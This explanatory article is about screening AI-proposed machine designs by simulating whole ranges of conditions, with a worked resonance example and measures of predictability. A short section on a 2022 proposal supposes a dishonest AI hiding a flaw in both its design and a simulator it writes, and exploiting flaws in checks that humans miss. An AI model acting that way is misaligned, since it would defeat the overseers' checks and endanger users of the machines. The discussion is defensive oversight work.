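# Screening AI-generated engineering designs for predictable behaviour by simulating ranges of conditions

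## AI-proposed designs and the idea of simulating a range

Engineers use computer simulation to predict how a machine would behave before building it. AI systems now propose machine parts, circuits and structures, and simulation is usually the first check on those designs too. This check often covers only one set of conditions, such as one load on one part at room temperature. A range screen is stricter because it accepts a design only if the simulated outcomes stay within stated limits over a whole bounded range of conditions, including combinations that a designer might not think to try.

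Engineers applied versions of this test to human designs long before language models existed. An AI system can produce many designs in an afternoon, including some in shapes that no engineer has experience with. Some people who work on AI safety also worry that a very capable system might propose a machine that does something its builders neither expected nor wanted.

### The basic terms

A *design* is the complete description of an object that someone intends to build, including any instructions for making it. The instructions matter because two washing machines built from the same drawings can behave differently if one factory tightens the bolts properly and the other doesn't.

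The *state* of the machine is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as the position and speed of the drum and the temperature of the water. A *parameter* is a quantity that stays fixed during one simulation run, such as the stiffness of the springs that hold the drum. Whether a quantity is a parameter or part of the state depends partly on the model. The weight of the laundry is a parameter in a simple model of the spin cycle, but it is part of the state in a more detailed model that includes the water the laundry loses as it spins.

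A *simulator* is a program that computes how a design would behave from a mathematical model of the physics. Many simulators take the starting state and the parameters, compute the forces, work out the state a fraction of a second later, and repeat. Others leave time out. Finite element analysis, the standard method for checking the strength of a part, divides the part into thousands of small pieces and solves for the stress in each piece under a steady load. An ordinary simulator of either kind needs one number for every quantity, including quantities that nobody knows exactly. For example, the engineer must enter a single spring stiffness even though stiffness varies from spring to spring.

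The *specification* is the written statement of which outcomes are acceptable. For the washing machine, it might require that the cabinet never shift by more than three millimetres during a spin. The *nominal case* is the single set of conditions that the designer treats as typical, perhaps four kilograms of evenly spread laundry, new springs and a level floor. The *operating range* is the bounded set of starting states and parameter values over which the design has to behave acceptably. Here it would run from an empty drum to a full one, and would include worn springs, a sloping floor and laundry bunched on one side. Other conditions in the range can be far from the nominal case, as when a single wet bath mat makes the machine thump during a spin.

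If the outcomes stay within a usefully small, known set for every condition in the operating range, the machine's behaviour is *predictable*.

### How AI systems design hardware

Most current work follows a loop. An AI system writes a design in a form that a program can read, such as a list of component values for a circuit or code that draws a shape. A simulator computes how the design would perform. The results go back to the AI system, which revises the design for the next simulation.

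*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the first half of this loop with EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks from nine fields, including robotics, structures, control systems and analog circuits. Each task comes with a description, a scoring rubric, a program that simulates the submitted design, and a reference design that shows the task is solvable. The score depends on how the submitted design performs in simulation, because there is no single right answer. For example, many different controllers can keep a tank at the right temperature.

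The best of the twelve language models, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.38% of the time, averaged over three attempts per task. Results varied widely by field, with one version of o3 passing about 69% of the time in robotics and no model passing any analog circuit task. These models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores reflect an early stage of AI design more than its current state.

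EngDesign has no common rule about the conditions under which a design must work. Each task has its own evaluation program, and the four-part format does not require a stated operating range. Some of the measures that Guo and colleagues list for control tasks allow for variation indirectly. For instance, a controller's gain margin is the factor by which the strength of its feedback loop could change before the system became unstable. This is useful information about conditions away from the nominal case, but it covers only one kind of change.

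*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs the full loop, with four AI agents cooperating to design load-bearing metal parts. The system is given a load case, which specifies where the part is fixed, which forces act on it and how much space it may fill. One agent plans the part, another writes the code that draws it, and a third checks the geometry. The fourth runs finite element analysis and reports the safety factor, which is the stress at which the material starts to deform permanently divided by the highest stress in the part. The system had at most ten rounds to reach a safety factor between 2 and 5 with as little material as possible. The agents could read the results of the physics checks but could not alter them.

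With feedback from the simulation, 49 of 83 designs (59.0%) fell within the target band. When Berger and colleagues switched off the physics tools and left the agents to judge parts by their appearance, 6 of 27 did (22.2%). The second sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008). The parts designed by appearance were mostly too strong rather than too weak, and at least half of those from each of the four language models compared were overbuilt.

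All of these tests used fixed load cases. The benchmark's 500 configurations come from 20 basic problems at five sizes and five force levels, but the system designs a new part for each configuration, so no single part had to withstand all five force levels. The safety factor provides the allowance for unexpected conditions instead. For a part that deforms in proportion to its load, a safety factor of 2 means that the same load could double before the metal yielded. It gives no such assurance about a force from another direction or a rhythmic force. Berger and colleagues leave moving loads and heat to future work.

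Time and model fees do not look like the main obstacles to checking more conditions. One round of the loop took about 29 seconds on average and cost between 2 and 20 US cents in model fees, depending on the model. A few extra load cases per design would add simulation time but no further calls to the language model unless a design failed one of them.

A third example produced physical hardware. In spring 2026, MIT ran the JARVIS Challenge, which gave 31 undergraduates in seven teams four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with AI as their main engineering partner. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, the goal was 50 to 100 pounds of thrust and five 60-second runs on ordinary jet fuel. The students had professional design and simulation software and nearly unlimited access to language models.

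Two teams had completed full engine tests by the end of May. 811 Crew's engine started, switched over to jet fuel and produced net thrust. The other team, Fast and Fractured, had to cut its run short when the rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. Fast and Fractured had relied heavily on AI to compare possible layouts, while 811 Crew had mostly resisted using it. Two engines are too few to show whether AI use explains the difference, and 811 Crew also knew more about turbines to begin with.

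The JARVIS tests used real engines under the conditions of the day. MIT AeroAstro mentions no simulation over varied conditions and gives no cause for the seizure. Still, the gap between a rotor and its housing changes as the parts heat up and spin faster, so it is a natural candidate for checking over a range of temperatures and speeds. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, said manufacturing remained the slowest step of the project. Finding a fault in simulation, before parts are made, therefore saves a good deal of time compared with finding it on a test stand.

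### A proposal from 2022

The suggestion to screen AI-proposed machines by simulating ranges of conditions appeared in the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* (2022) on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. The thread invited people to post ideas they had no time to develop, and this one is only a few sentences long. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across most intellectual work.

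The commenter's plan begins with asking the AGI for a physics simulator that takes a range of starting conditions and returns a range of results, rather than one exact value for each. People would then run the AI's proposed machines through the simulator, which might separate the more predictable aspects of a machine's behaviour from the less predictable ones. The commenter called the predictable aspects "low-entropy", but admitted that this was probably a misuse of the term. People would also test the simulator against real-world measurements that the AI had never had access to.

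A range of ending conditions could mean either an output, the spread of results that the simulator computes, or an input, the set of acceptable results that someone specifies beforehand. A range screen needs both, because it compares the computed spread with the specification.

*Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, another LessWrong post, presents a longer version of the idea. It proposes a program that would take a partial description of a physical system and infer whatever it can about what will happen. A vaguer description would produce a vaguer answer. The post contrasts this with running an ordinary simulator many times on particular cases. If a machine does something strange only in specific circumstances within the range, the program should either detect the strange behaviour or state which kinds of strange behaviour it cannot rule out.

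If a simulator can return "cannot rule this out", its users have grounds to reject a design without having found an actual failure. The post supports this approach with passages from *Radical Abundance*, a book by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler. Drexler argues that engineers, unlike scientists, can choose which systems to work on, and so can keep to those they can predict well enough with existing knowledge. A screen can likewise reject any AI-proposed machine whose behaviour is too hard to forecast, though this means losing some good designs along with the bad.

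People who don't trust an AI enough to build the machine it designs have little reason to trust a physics simulator it writes, since a dishonest system could hide the same flaw in both. As a partial answer, another comment in the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* recommends asking for programs that are narrow, short and readable, since people can inspect those more easily than the AI itself. It adds that several programs built on different principles should give matching results, and that a program which predicts the outcome of a construction procedure should also correctly predict the outcomes of past procedures.

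The difficulty is smaller than it looks for ordinary engineering, because people have already written good simulators. The systems in the previous examples used established tools for stress analysis and circuit simulation. The longer post is mainly about more exotic machines, especially molecular nanotechnology, which has far less established software and far less measured data to test that software against.

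The commenter described the aim as a "probabilistic safety-measure", meaning one that makes it harder for an AI to propose a machine, or instructions for making one, that would behave unexpectedly. The phrase also appears in a reader's reply to *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, a related LessWrong post about checking the output of an untrusted system. The reader explained that such checks give only probabilistic safety because the checking method might always have a flaw that the AI can see and its users can't. The reader thought such measures could still be worthwhile if people stacked many of them in the right way.

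### Two brackets and one range

A small calculation shows how a design can pass under nominal conditions and fail badly under slightly different ones. Suppose the washing machine needs a bracket to hold its pump, and an AI system proposes two designs, A and B. During the spin cycle, the drum turns 20 times a second, and each turn pushes the bracket once.

A bracket with a weight on it has a natural frequency, the rate at which it would swing back and forth if someone struck it once and let go. When the pushes come at nearly that rate, each one arrives in step with the swing and the motion builds up. This is resonance. The standard formula for a simple vibrating part is

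M = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

The amplification M is the size of the vibration divided by the distance the bracket would bend if the same force pushed on it steadily. The ratio r is the drive frequency (here 20 pushes a second) divided by the natural frequency. The damping ratio ζ (zeta) measures how quickly the bracket loses vibrational energy. It is 0.02 throughout this example, which is low enough that the bracket keeps vibrating for a while after a knock. Under the specification, M must not exceed 5.

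Design A has a natural frequency of 25 swings a second, so r = 20/25 = 0.8 and r² = 0.64. The first term under the root is (1 − 0.64)² = 0.1296 and the second is (2 × 0.02 × 0.8)² = 0.0010. They add up to 0.1306, which has a square root of 0.361, so M = 1/0.361, or about 2.8. Design B has a natural frequency of 50 swings a second, so r = 0.4, and the same steps give an M of about 1.2. Both designs pass in the nominal case. Design A appears to have an ample margin, since its vibration could grow by a factor of 1.8 before reaching the limit.

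Brackets differ in stiffness because of material, wear and how tightly someone fastened them, so we assume that stiffness varies by 20% either way. We also assume that drum speed varies by 10% either way. The natural frequency is proportional to the square root of the stiffness, so r² is proportional to the square of the speed and inversely proportional to the stiffness. The fastest drum with the softest bracket therefore multiplies r² by 1.1²/0.8 = 1.5125, and the slowest drum with the stiffest bracket multiplies it by 0.9²/1.2 = 0.675.

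For A, the fast and soft combination gives r² = 0.64 × 1.5125 = 0.968. The first term under the root is (1 − 0.968)² = 0.0010, and the second is 0.0016 × 0.968 = 0.0015. The square root of their sum is 0.0507, so M is 19.7, nearly four times the limit. The table gives the results for both designs.

| Stiffness | Drum speed | r² for A | M for A | r² for B | M for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nominal | nominal | 0.640 | 2.77 | 0.160 | 1.19 |
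| +20% | −10% | 0.432 | 1.76 | 0.108 | 1.12 |
| −20% | nominal | 0.800 | 4.92 | 0.200 | 1.25 |
| nominal | +10% | 0.774 | 4.38 | 0.194 | 1.24 |
| −20% | +10% | 0.968 | 19.7 | 0.242 | 1.32 |

M rises steadily with r until r is almost exactly 1, and neither design reaches that point, so the second and last rows give the true extremes. Over the whole operating range, M varies from about 1.8 to 19.7 for A and from about 1.1 to 1.3 for B, so only B passes the range screen.

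In the two middle rows, the engineer changes only one quantity and A passes. It barely passes when the bracket is 20% softer and the speed is unchanged, and it also passes when the speed is 10% higher and the stiffness is unchanged. A exceeds the limit only when both change together, so an engineer who took the natural precaution of varying one quantity at a time would have approved the bracket.

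To have twice A's natural frequency while holding the same pump, B must be four times as stiff, which usually requires more material. A design loop that searches for the lightest part that passes in the nominal case would therefore tend to pick A.

Instead of replacing A, engineers could add damping. About five times as much would keep M within the limit across the range. They could also control the conditions more tightly. If the factory held stiffness to within 10% and the motor's speed stayed within 5%, the worst value of M would drop to about 4.6, and the bracket would pass unchanged.

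## What it means for a design's behaviour to be predictable

The stiffer of the two pump brackets passed its range screen because its vibration hardly varied between the best and worst conditions. This makes one quantity predictable over one range of stiffness and drum speed. This result doesn't show whether the bracket will rust through in fifteen years. Whether a design is predictable depends on the operating range, outcomes and time span chosen for the assessment.

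Whether a design's behaviour is predictable depends on which behaviour the specification covers, the conditions of use, and how far ahead the forecast extends. An engineer can forecast quite well how much water laundry will hold after a washing machine's spin cycle, but nobody can forecast where a particular sock will end up. The machine is therefore predictable if the specification is about dampness, but not if it is about the position of each item. A forecast that works for evenly spread laundry may fail for a single wet bath mat. An engineer who is sure that the door seal will last another hundred washes may have little idea whether it will last three thousand.

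In symbols, let X be the set of starting states in the operating range, P the set of parameter values and T the time span. Let y(x, p, t) be the outcome at time t of a run that starts in state x with parameters p. The outcome set is

Y = { y(x, p, t) : x in X, p in P, 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

The design is predictable if someone knows, before the machine runs, a set K that contains all of Y and is small enough to be useful. How small K must be depends on the decision. For someone deciding whether to wash a wool jumper, knowing that the water will be between 28 and 32 °C is enough, but a range of 5 to 95 °C is too wide.

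Nobody can rely on Y being small until someone has worked out that it is. Analysis can therefore make a design predictable without changing any of its parts.

### Determinism, robustness, safety and understanding

A machine is deterministic if its exact state at one moment allows only one future. This doesn't make it predictable, because nobody knows the exact state. *The End of Classical Determinism* (Sommerer, 1995) describes a particle that slides in a valley with two dips, while friction slows it and a rhythmic force pushes it back and forth. Nothing in the model is random, yet a tiny error in the starting position eventually makes a detailed forecast worthless. A device can also behave predictably even though its parts behave randomly. Many household smoke detectors contain a speck of radioactive americium. Each atom decays at random, but there are so many atoms that the electric current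 they sustain is steady until smoke gets in.

A robust design keeps doing its job when conditions change. A fuse stops doing its job of carrying current when too much current melts the wire inside it. An electrician can predict this for a wide range of overloads, so the fuse is predictable without being robust.

Safety is also different from predictability. A paper aeroplane is safe even though nobody can predict where it will land.

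People can also understand a machine without being able to predict it. A double pendulum is one rod hanging from the end of another, and a child can see how it works, but nobody can forecast its motion for long after a hard push. Conversely, an AI system might design a bracket with struts at odd angles that no engineer can explain, but that still bends by between 1.0 and 1.2 millimetres in every condition in the range. A range screen could accept that bracket. Understanding it would still help engineers guess what it might do outside the range.

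### Width and entropy

The simplest measure of predictability is the width of the outcome set,

W = max y − min y

where the maximum and minimum cover every condition in the operating range and every moment in the time span. A small W means that the outcome barely depends on the conditions.

Forecasters often use an average spread instead. Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, starts with an ensemble, a collection of all the states that might be the true one. The uncertainty is the root-mean-square distance of the members from their mean:

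U = √( (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − x̄|² )

Here xᵢ is the state of member i, x̄ is the mean of the states and N is the number of members. U is a good guide to the typical error, but it can be small even when a rare member is extreme. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 simulated washing machines shift by 1 millimetre during a spin and the last one shifts by 21. U is then about 0.6 millimetres, while W is 20. If the specification allows 3 millimetres, an engineer who looked only at U would miss the failure.

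Averages are also misleading when the outcomes fall into separate groups. Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, follows an ensemble through a simplified weather model whose states form two wings. Once the members are divided between the wings, the forecast with the smallest average squared error lies in the gap between them, where the system has no chance of being.

In such cases it makes more sense to sort the outcomes into classes and calculate their entropy,

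H = Σ pⱼ log₂(1/pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of runs that end in class j. H is zero if every run ends in the same class, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ n bits if the runs spread evenly over n classes. For a door latch that always closes, H is 0. If the latch closes half the time, H is 1 bit, and if it closes 99 times in 100, H is about 0.08 bits.

This is probably close to what the commenter behind the 2022 proposal meant by "low-entropy" behaviour. The term fits well if it refers to classes of outcomes, but the commenter's doubt about it is understandable because entropy has another meaning in thermodynamics. The steam in a turbine has plenty of thermodynamic entropy even if the turbine always turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute.

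The entropy H depends on how people define the classes and how likely they think each condition is. If one class covered every outcome, every machine would have an entropy of zero.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Two washing machine brackets that start out vibrating slightly differently soon both come to rest, so the difference between them shrinks. In other machines small differences grow, and the Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast they do so on average. If two runs start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, the distance after time t is roughly

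δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

When λ is negative, the runs come together. When it is positive and the motion stays within bounds, the system is chaotic. To find out how long a forecast lasts, an engineer sets δ(t) equal to the largest tolerable error and solves for t:

prediction time = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose a swinging arm has a λ of 1 per second, a sensor measures its starting position to within 1 millimetre, and the user can tolerate an error of 100 millimetres. The prediction time is ln 100, or 4.6 seconds. A sensor ten times as precise would raise it to ln 1,000, or 6.9 seconds, and each further tenfold improvement would add another 2.3 seconds. A forecast one minute ahead would require an initial error less than a trillionth the width of an atomic nucleus.

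Sommerer does a similar calculation for the particle in the valley, which has a λ of 0.135 in the model's units. The error grows as large as the motion itself after about 50 oscillations with eight-digit precision, or about 120 with twenty digits. It then stops growing, because the particle stays in its dip. At that point the forecaster knows only that the particle is somewhere in its usual pattern of motion, which is enough for some purposes.

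Smith thinks that Lyapunov exponents are a poor guide to predictability because they describe infinitely small errors averaged over infinitely long times, while a forecaster deals with real errors over a limited time. For example, an error that doubles at every step gives the same exponent as one that halves at nine steps out of ten and grows about 500,000-fold at the remaining step. Smith prefers to look at how long an error takes to double from a particular state. In the simplified weather model, the doubling time varies a great deal, and in some regions every small error shrinks for a while.

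An engineer should therefore treat a positive λ as a reason to examine a machine's design more closely, but not as grounds for rejecting it. The engineer can tell little from a single value about which starting states in the operating range cause trouble.

### Machines with several possible end states

Often people need to know only where a machine settles, not its exact motion. An *attractor* is a state or pattern of motion that a system settles into, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that lead to it. The particle in the valley has two attractors, one in each dip.

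Engineers usually test stability by calculating the effect of a very small push. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, argue that this is too local. Their illustration is a marble that sits in a dip in a track, surrounded by honey. The curve of the track at the bottom of the dip determines how quickly the marble returns after a nudge, but it gives no information about how far someone can push the marble before it rolls away for good. Their alternative is *basin stability*, the share of starting states that lead back to the desired behaviour:

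S = volume of (B ∩ Q) / volume of Q

B is the basin of the desired attractor, and Q is the region of starting states under study. To estimate S, a researcher picks T starting states at random from Q, simulates each one, and divides M, the number of runs that reach the desired attractor, by T.

The two approaches can give different results, as in a simple model of the Amazon rainforest with two stable states, forest and savanna. As the climate gets drier, the forest's basin shrinks, so less deforestation is enough to turn the forest into savanna. Yet the forest recovers from tiny disturbances just as quickly as before.

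Menck and colleagues also used basin stability to study the layout of power grids. All the generators in a grid have to run at the same frequency. Calculations based on small disturbances implied that networks would stay in step best if their connections were random, but real grids are much more regular. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 chaotic oscillators and found that the basin stability of the synchronised state fell exponentially as the connections became more random. They also found that the layouts of four real power grids and four animal nerve networks lay between the regular and random extremes. They conjecture that such networks are a compromise between resisting small disturbances and recovering from large ones. Because the simulated units were abstract oscillators rather than generators, the result is about patterns of connection, and an operator can't use it to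 estimate how likely a particular grid is to fail.

Stronger coupling doesn't always help either. *Multistability and Variations in Basin of Attraction in Power-grid Systems* (2018) describes earlier work on small systems in which basin stability sometimes dropped suddenly as coupling increased.

The value of S depends on the choice of Q. *The impact of model detail on power grid resilience measures* (2015), for instance, disturbs one point of the grid at a time and keeps the change in frequency below a chosen maximum. For a range screen, Q should be the set of starting states in the operating range. If only one end state is acceptable, the design should pass only if S is exactly 1, because an S of 0.98 means that one start in fifty leads to a different end state. A later section covers the error in estimating S from a limited number of runs.

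### Final-state sensitivity

Basin stability is a measure of how big a basin is, but the shape of its edge matters as well. Suppose a factory can set a machine's starting state to within a distance ε. If the nearest basin boundary is further away than ε, the end state is certain. If it is closer, the machine may end up on either side. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that systems with several attractors commonly require very accurate starting conditions for a reliable forecast of the end state. They defined an exponent α that describes how the uncertain share f of starting states depends on ε:

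f(ε) ∝ ε^α

For a smooth boundary, α is 1, so halving ε halves the uncertain share. But many boundaries are fractal, meaning they show new detail at every magnification, like a coastline. For these, α is below 1. If α is 0.2, halving the uncertain share requires 2^(1/0.2) = 2⁵ = 32 times better precision, and cutting it to a tenth requires 100,000 times better precision.

*Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics* (Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán, 2009) explains how researchers measure α. They simulate many starting states three times each, once unchanged, once shifted by ε and once shifted by −ε. A starting state is certain if all three runs reach the same attractor. The researchers repeat this for many values of ε and plot ln f against ln ε. The slope of the line is α.

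McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical systems. How much greater precision helps varies between systems. For Sommerer's particle, α is 0.85, so doubling the precision reduces the uncertain share by a factor of about 1.8. In the model of two coupled nerve cells in *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025), reducing the uncertain share tenfold requires about 400,000 times better precision. Grebogi, Kostelich and colleagues (1987) found that the boundaries of a mechanical system, the kicked double rotor, have different properties in different regions, and that these regions can intertwine on arbitrarily fine scales. An α measured in one part of the operating range may therefore be wrong for another part.

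Small errors in a parameter can also make behaviour hard to predict. Joglekar, Ott and Yorke (2014) studied systems in which a small change in a parameter can turn chaotic behaviour into non-chaotic behaviour or the reverse. The probability that an error of size ε could cause such a switch also commonly follows a power law in ε. A manufacturer who pays for tighter tolerances may therefore gain much less certainty than expected.

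Often the best solution is to stay away from the boundary. Sommerer compares the boundary to a continental divide. In the mountains of Montana it can be hard to tell which ocean a stream will reach, but in most places there is no doubt. If the whole operating range lies well inside one basin, it doesn't matter how intricate the boundary is elsewhere.

This solution fails for *riddled* basins, in which every starting state has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different attractor. Sommerer and the physicist Edward Ott found such basins in 1993 by letting the particle move in two dimensions instead of one. The system was still an ordinary mechanical one, with a single particle, friction and a rhythmic push.

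Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues (2016), in *Basin entropy*, propose a measure that reflects both the size of the basins and how finely they mix. They divide the starting states into N small boxes, simulate 25 starts from each box, calculate the entropy of the end states within each box, and take the average:

S_b = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(1/pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of starting states in box i that reach attractor j. S_b is zero if there is only one attractor. Daza and colleagues compare four systems with two attractors each, all with a basin stability of one half. Two have smooth boundaries with an α of 1, and two have riddled basins with an α of 0. Basin entropy is the only one of the three measures that has a different value for each system. It also depends on box size, and a sensible size for a real machine is about as large as the error in setting its starting state.

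### Four hard cases

A predictable machine can be extremely harmful, so the limits in the specification have to exclude the harm. For example, a bomb that explodes every time someone presses the button is predictable by any of these measures if the outcome is whether it explodes. The same bomb is unpredictable if the outcome is where each fragment lands, which also matters to anyone nearby.

The liquid in an industrial mixer swirls chaotically, so nobody can forecast the path of a single drop, but the average composition of what comes out may still be steady to within 1%. The mixer is predictable if the specification concerns that average, but the averaging time has to match the use. A paint factory that fills a ten-litre bucket from the outlet can rely on an average over several seconds, but a drug company that fills a capsule in a twentieth of a second can't, because a brief streak of unmixed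 ingredient could fill a whole capsule.

The third case is a latch that settles either open or closed, so its outcome set has only two members. If either position is acceptable, the latch is predictable enough. But if an open latch lets a door swing into someone's face, a forecast of "open or closed" is useless. The engineer could restrict the range of conditions, for example by requiring people to push the door with a certain force, or add a spring that leaves the latch with only one resting position. The spring is better if people forget to push hard.

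The hardest case is a machine that works well except in one very narrow region, such as a pump that shakes itself apart between 1,203.1 and 1,203.2 revolutions a minute. If that region makes up a millionth of the operating range, 99.9999% of the conditions lead to acceptable behaviour and the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.00002 bits, so an average would make the pump look almost perfect. By the definition above, the pump is unpredictable while the region is unknown, because no one can name a small set that contains all of its outcomes. Once engineers find the region, they can exclude it from the operating range. Ships' engines often have a barred speed range of this kind, which crews pass through quickly because the shaft vibrates too much there.

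### Choosing designs that people can analyse

*Exploratory engineering* is Drexler's name for the extreme version of his idea that engineers can keep to systems they can predict. It uses known physics to work out what machines could do, even if nobody yet has the tools to build them. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his example of large rockets. In the early 20th century, people understood the physics of rocket propulsion well but lacked the metalworking and engineering skills to build the rockets.

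In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler writes that conventional engineering aims at "competitive products" and exploratory engineering at "confident knowledge". An engineer who can't test a machine needs wide margins to be confident about it. *Margins in design* (Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) defines a margin as the difference between the value a design needs in order to work and the value it provides. For example, if a calculation of a part's strength could be wrong by a factor of two, the engineer can design the part to be five times as strong as the load requires. Even in the worst case, it will be 2.5 times as strong as necessary.

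*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book that discusses designs for molecular machinery, recommends choosing solutions with many similar alternatives that also work. This is good advice for ordinary parts too, because if slight variations of a design all work, a part with small manufacturing errors probably will too.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also repeats an argument of Drexler's that is less useful for screening. In his example, a machine needs five subsystems, including a motor and a vacuum pump, and engineers have ten plausible options for each. If every option has an independent 50% chance of working, a machine with one particular option for each subsystem works with a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The probability that at least one option works for every subsystem is (1 − (1/2)¹⁰)⁵, or 99.5%. An exploratory engineer can therefore be almost certain that such a machine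 is possible, even though any given design for it would probably fail. Range screening is used to assess the particular design that someone is going to build, so being almost certain that some design works is not enough.

Rejecting good designs because they are hard to analyse does little harm when an AI system can easily propose others. If each proposal took one round of Berger and colleagues' design loop and only one in a hundred passed, finding a passing design would take no more than about 50 minutes and $20 in model fees, plus the resources needed to run the range screen.

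The loss is greater if the designs that are hard to analyse are also the best ones. Wide margins usually mean more material, which hardly matters in a washing machine but makes an aeroplane burn more fuel on every flight. On a spacecraft, the extra weight might leave no acceptable design at all. A general ban on chaotic behaviour would be worse still, because it would rule out every jet engine for the turbulence in its combustion chamber, even if the engine's thrust was steady.

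A small change can sometimes make an unpredictable design usable. If an arm swings chaotically, the engineer can fit a strong rubber stop on each side so that it can't move more than five centimetres either way. The engineer then knows the limits of the arm's movement, even though its exact position still can't be forecast.

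## Choosing the range of starting and operating conditions

The rubber stops limit the arm's movement only while they stay in place. A range screen that never simulates worn or missing stops will pass the arm anyway, so whoever sets the operating range has to decide whether to include those conditions. They have to make the same decision about every other condition that could change.

### What to vary

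A garage door motor may have to run under many kinds of conditions. The starting state varies because someone may press the button while the door is half open or still moving. The load changes when wind pushes on the door, and the environment changes when cold weather thickens the grease. The steel in the springs differs from batch to batch, and the installer may leave the rails a few millimetres out of line. After ten thousand openings, the rollers are worn and the springs are weaker. Parts can also fail outright, for instance when a spider's web covers the sensor that should stop the door from closing on a bicycle. People may also misuse the door, for example by letting children ride up on it.

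Researchers state some of these conditions more often than others. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveyed 104 papers that offer guarantees about machines controlled by software, and labelled the assumptions behind each guarantee. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model, while faults and human behaviour each made up less than 6%. The survey left out research on how people interact with such machines, which probably explains part of the gap for human behaviour. It also found that many safety guarantees hold only for a declared set of starting states. For example, a guarantee that covers a garage door only when it starts fully open does not apply if someone presses the button when the door is half open.

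### Variation and ignorance

An engineer can be unsure about a spring's stiffness because the springs differ from one another, which is natural variation, or because they are all alike but nobody has measured them, which is ignorance. Measuring more springs reduces the ignorance but not the variation. If one spring in eight is too soft, about one door in eight will malfunction, but if there is a one-in-eight chance that the whole batch is too soft, either every door will malfunction or none will.

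Suppose that the spring's stiffness lies between 80% and 120% of its nominal value, and that the door closes too hard if the stiffness is below 85%. If this interval is all the engineer knows, they can conclude only that some springs in the range would cause a failure. Assuming that every value in the interval is equally likely would give a failure rate of 12.5%, but the engineer has no evidence for that assumption.

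With a probability distribution, the engineer can say more. If the stiffness follows a bell curve with a mean of 100% and a standard deviation of 5%, about one spring in 740 is below 85%. But perhaps the engineer has tested only thirty springs and trusts the mean and standard deviation but not the bell shape. The engineer can then consider the set of all distributions with that mean and standard deviation. For a value at least d below the mean, a standard inequality gives

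probability ≤ σ² / (σ² + d²) = 5² / (5² + 15²) = 0.10

where σ is the standard deviation and d is 15 here. The failure rate could therefore be as high as one in ten, 74 times the figure from the bell curve.

Dapogny, Prando and Thibert (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization*, match these descriptions to three ways of optimising a design. An engineer who knows only the bounds minimises the worst outcome. An engineer who knows the distribution usually optimises the average outcome or the probability of failure. An engineer who has a set of possible distributions optimises the worst average that any of them could produce. Dapogny and colleagues use the third approach because engineers rarely know the true distribution and often have to estimate it from a few samples.

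A range screen uses intervals because it requires acceptable outcomes everywhere in the range. Probability still matters for choosing where the intervals end, because many quantities, such as wind speed, have no natural maximum. If the range ends at the gust speed exceeded once in 50 years on average, a door that lasts 20 years has about a 33% chance of being hit by a stronger gust.

### Ranges that engineers write down

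Companies that build automated vehicles specify the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including the type of road, the weather and the time of day. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls these conditions the *operational design domain*. The domain of a small shuttle bus might be the mapped streets of one town, in daylight and without snow, at up to 40 kilometres an hour.

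An operational design domain also restricts how people may use the vehicle. If the developers never tested the shuttle in snow, it has to stay in the depot when it snows, and if snow starts during a trip, it has to stop safely or hand over to a driver. This works only if someone or something can detect that conditions have left the domain. A washing machine can weigh its laundry and block the spin cycle if the drum is overloaded, but most machines can't detect that a bracket has gone soft. Since they can't avoid running with soft brackets, the range screen has to include them.

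By a similar convention, circuit designers vary the manufacturing process, supply voltage and temperature, and call each combination of extreme values a *corner*. *PPAAS* (2025), which describes an AI method for choosing component sizes, gives typical ranges of ±10% for the voltage and −40 to 125 °C for the temperature, with 27 °C as the standard value.

Corner checks have caught faults in AI-generated circuits. In *White-Box Reasoning* (2025), a language model sized an amplifier's transistors using detailed transistor data. After five rounds, the amplifier's gain-bandwidth product, a measure of its speed, was 17.92 MHz in one corner, below the 19.0 MHz target. The model fixed this in the next round, and the design passed in every corner. Without the transistor data, the model needed 15 rounds to barely pass in the typical case, and that design failed the corner check.

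### Too narrow and too wide

Pump bracket A from the earlier example fails over the full range of stiffness and drum speed but passes over a smaller one. If the engineer screens it over the smaller range and the factory can't hold those tolerances, the result is a false pass.

Bracket B also fails if the range is wide enough. If the stiffness could fall by 60% while the drum ran 50% too fast, r² would rise from 0.16 to 0.9 and the amplification would be about 9.3, over the limit of 5. No bracket would pass if the range included a crack all the way through it. A less extreme but still wide range makes designs heavier or slower. Dapogny and colleagues write that worst-case methods are often too pessimistic because they sacrifice normal performance to prepare for something unlikely.

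One solution is to set different specifications for different parts of the range. The bracket's vibration has to stay within the limit in ordinary use, but if the bracket is cracked, it may be enough that the pump doesn't flood the kitchen.

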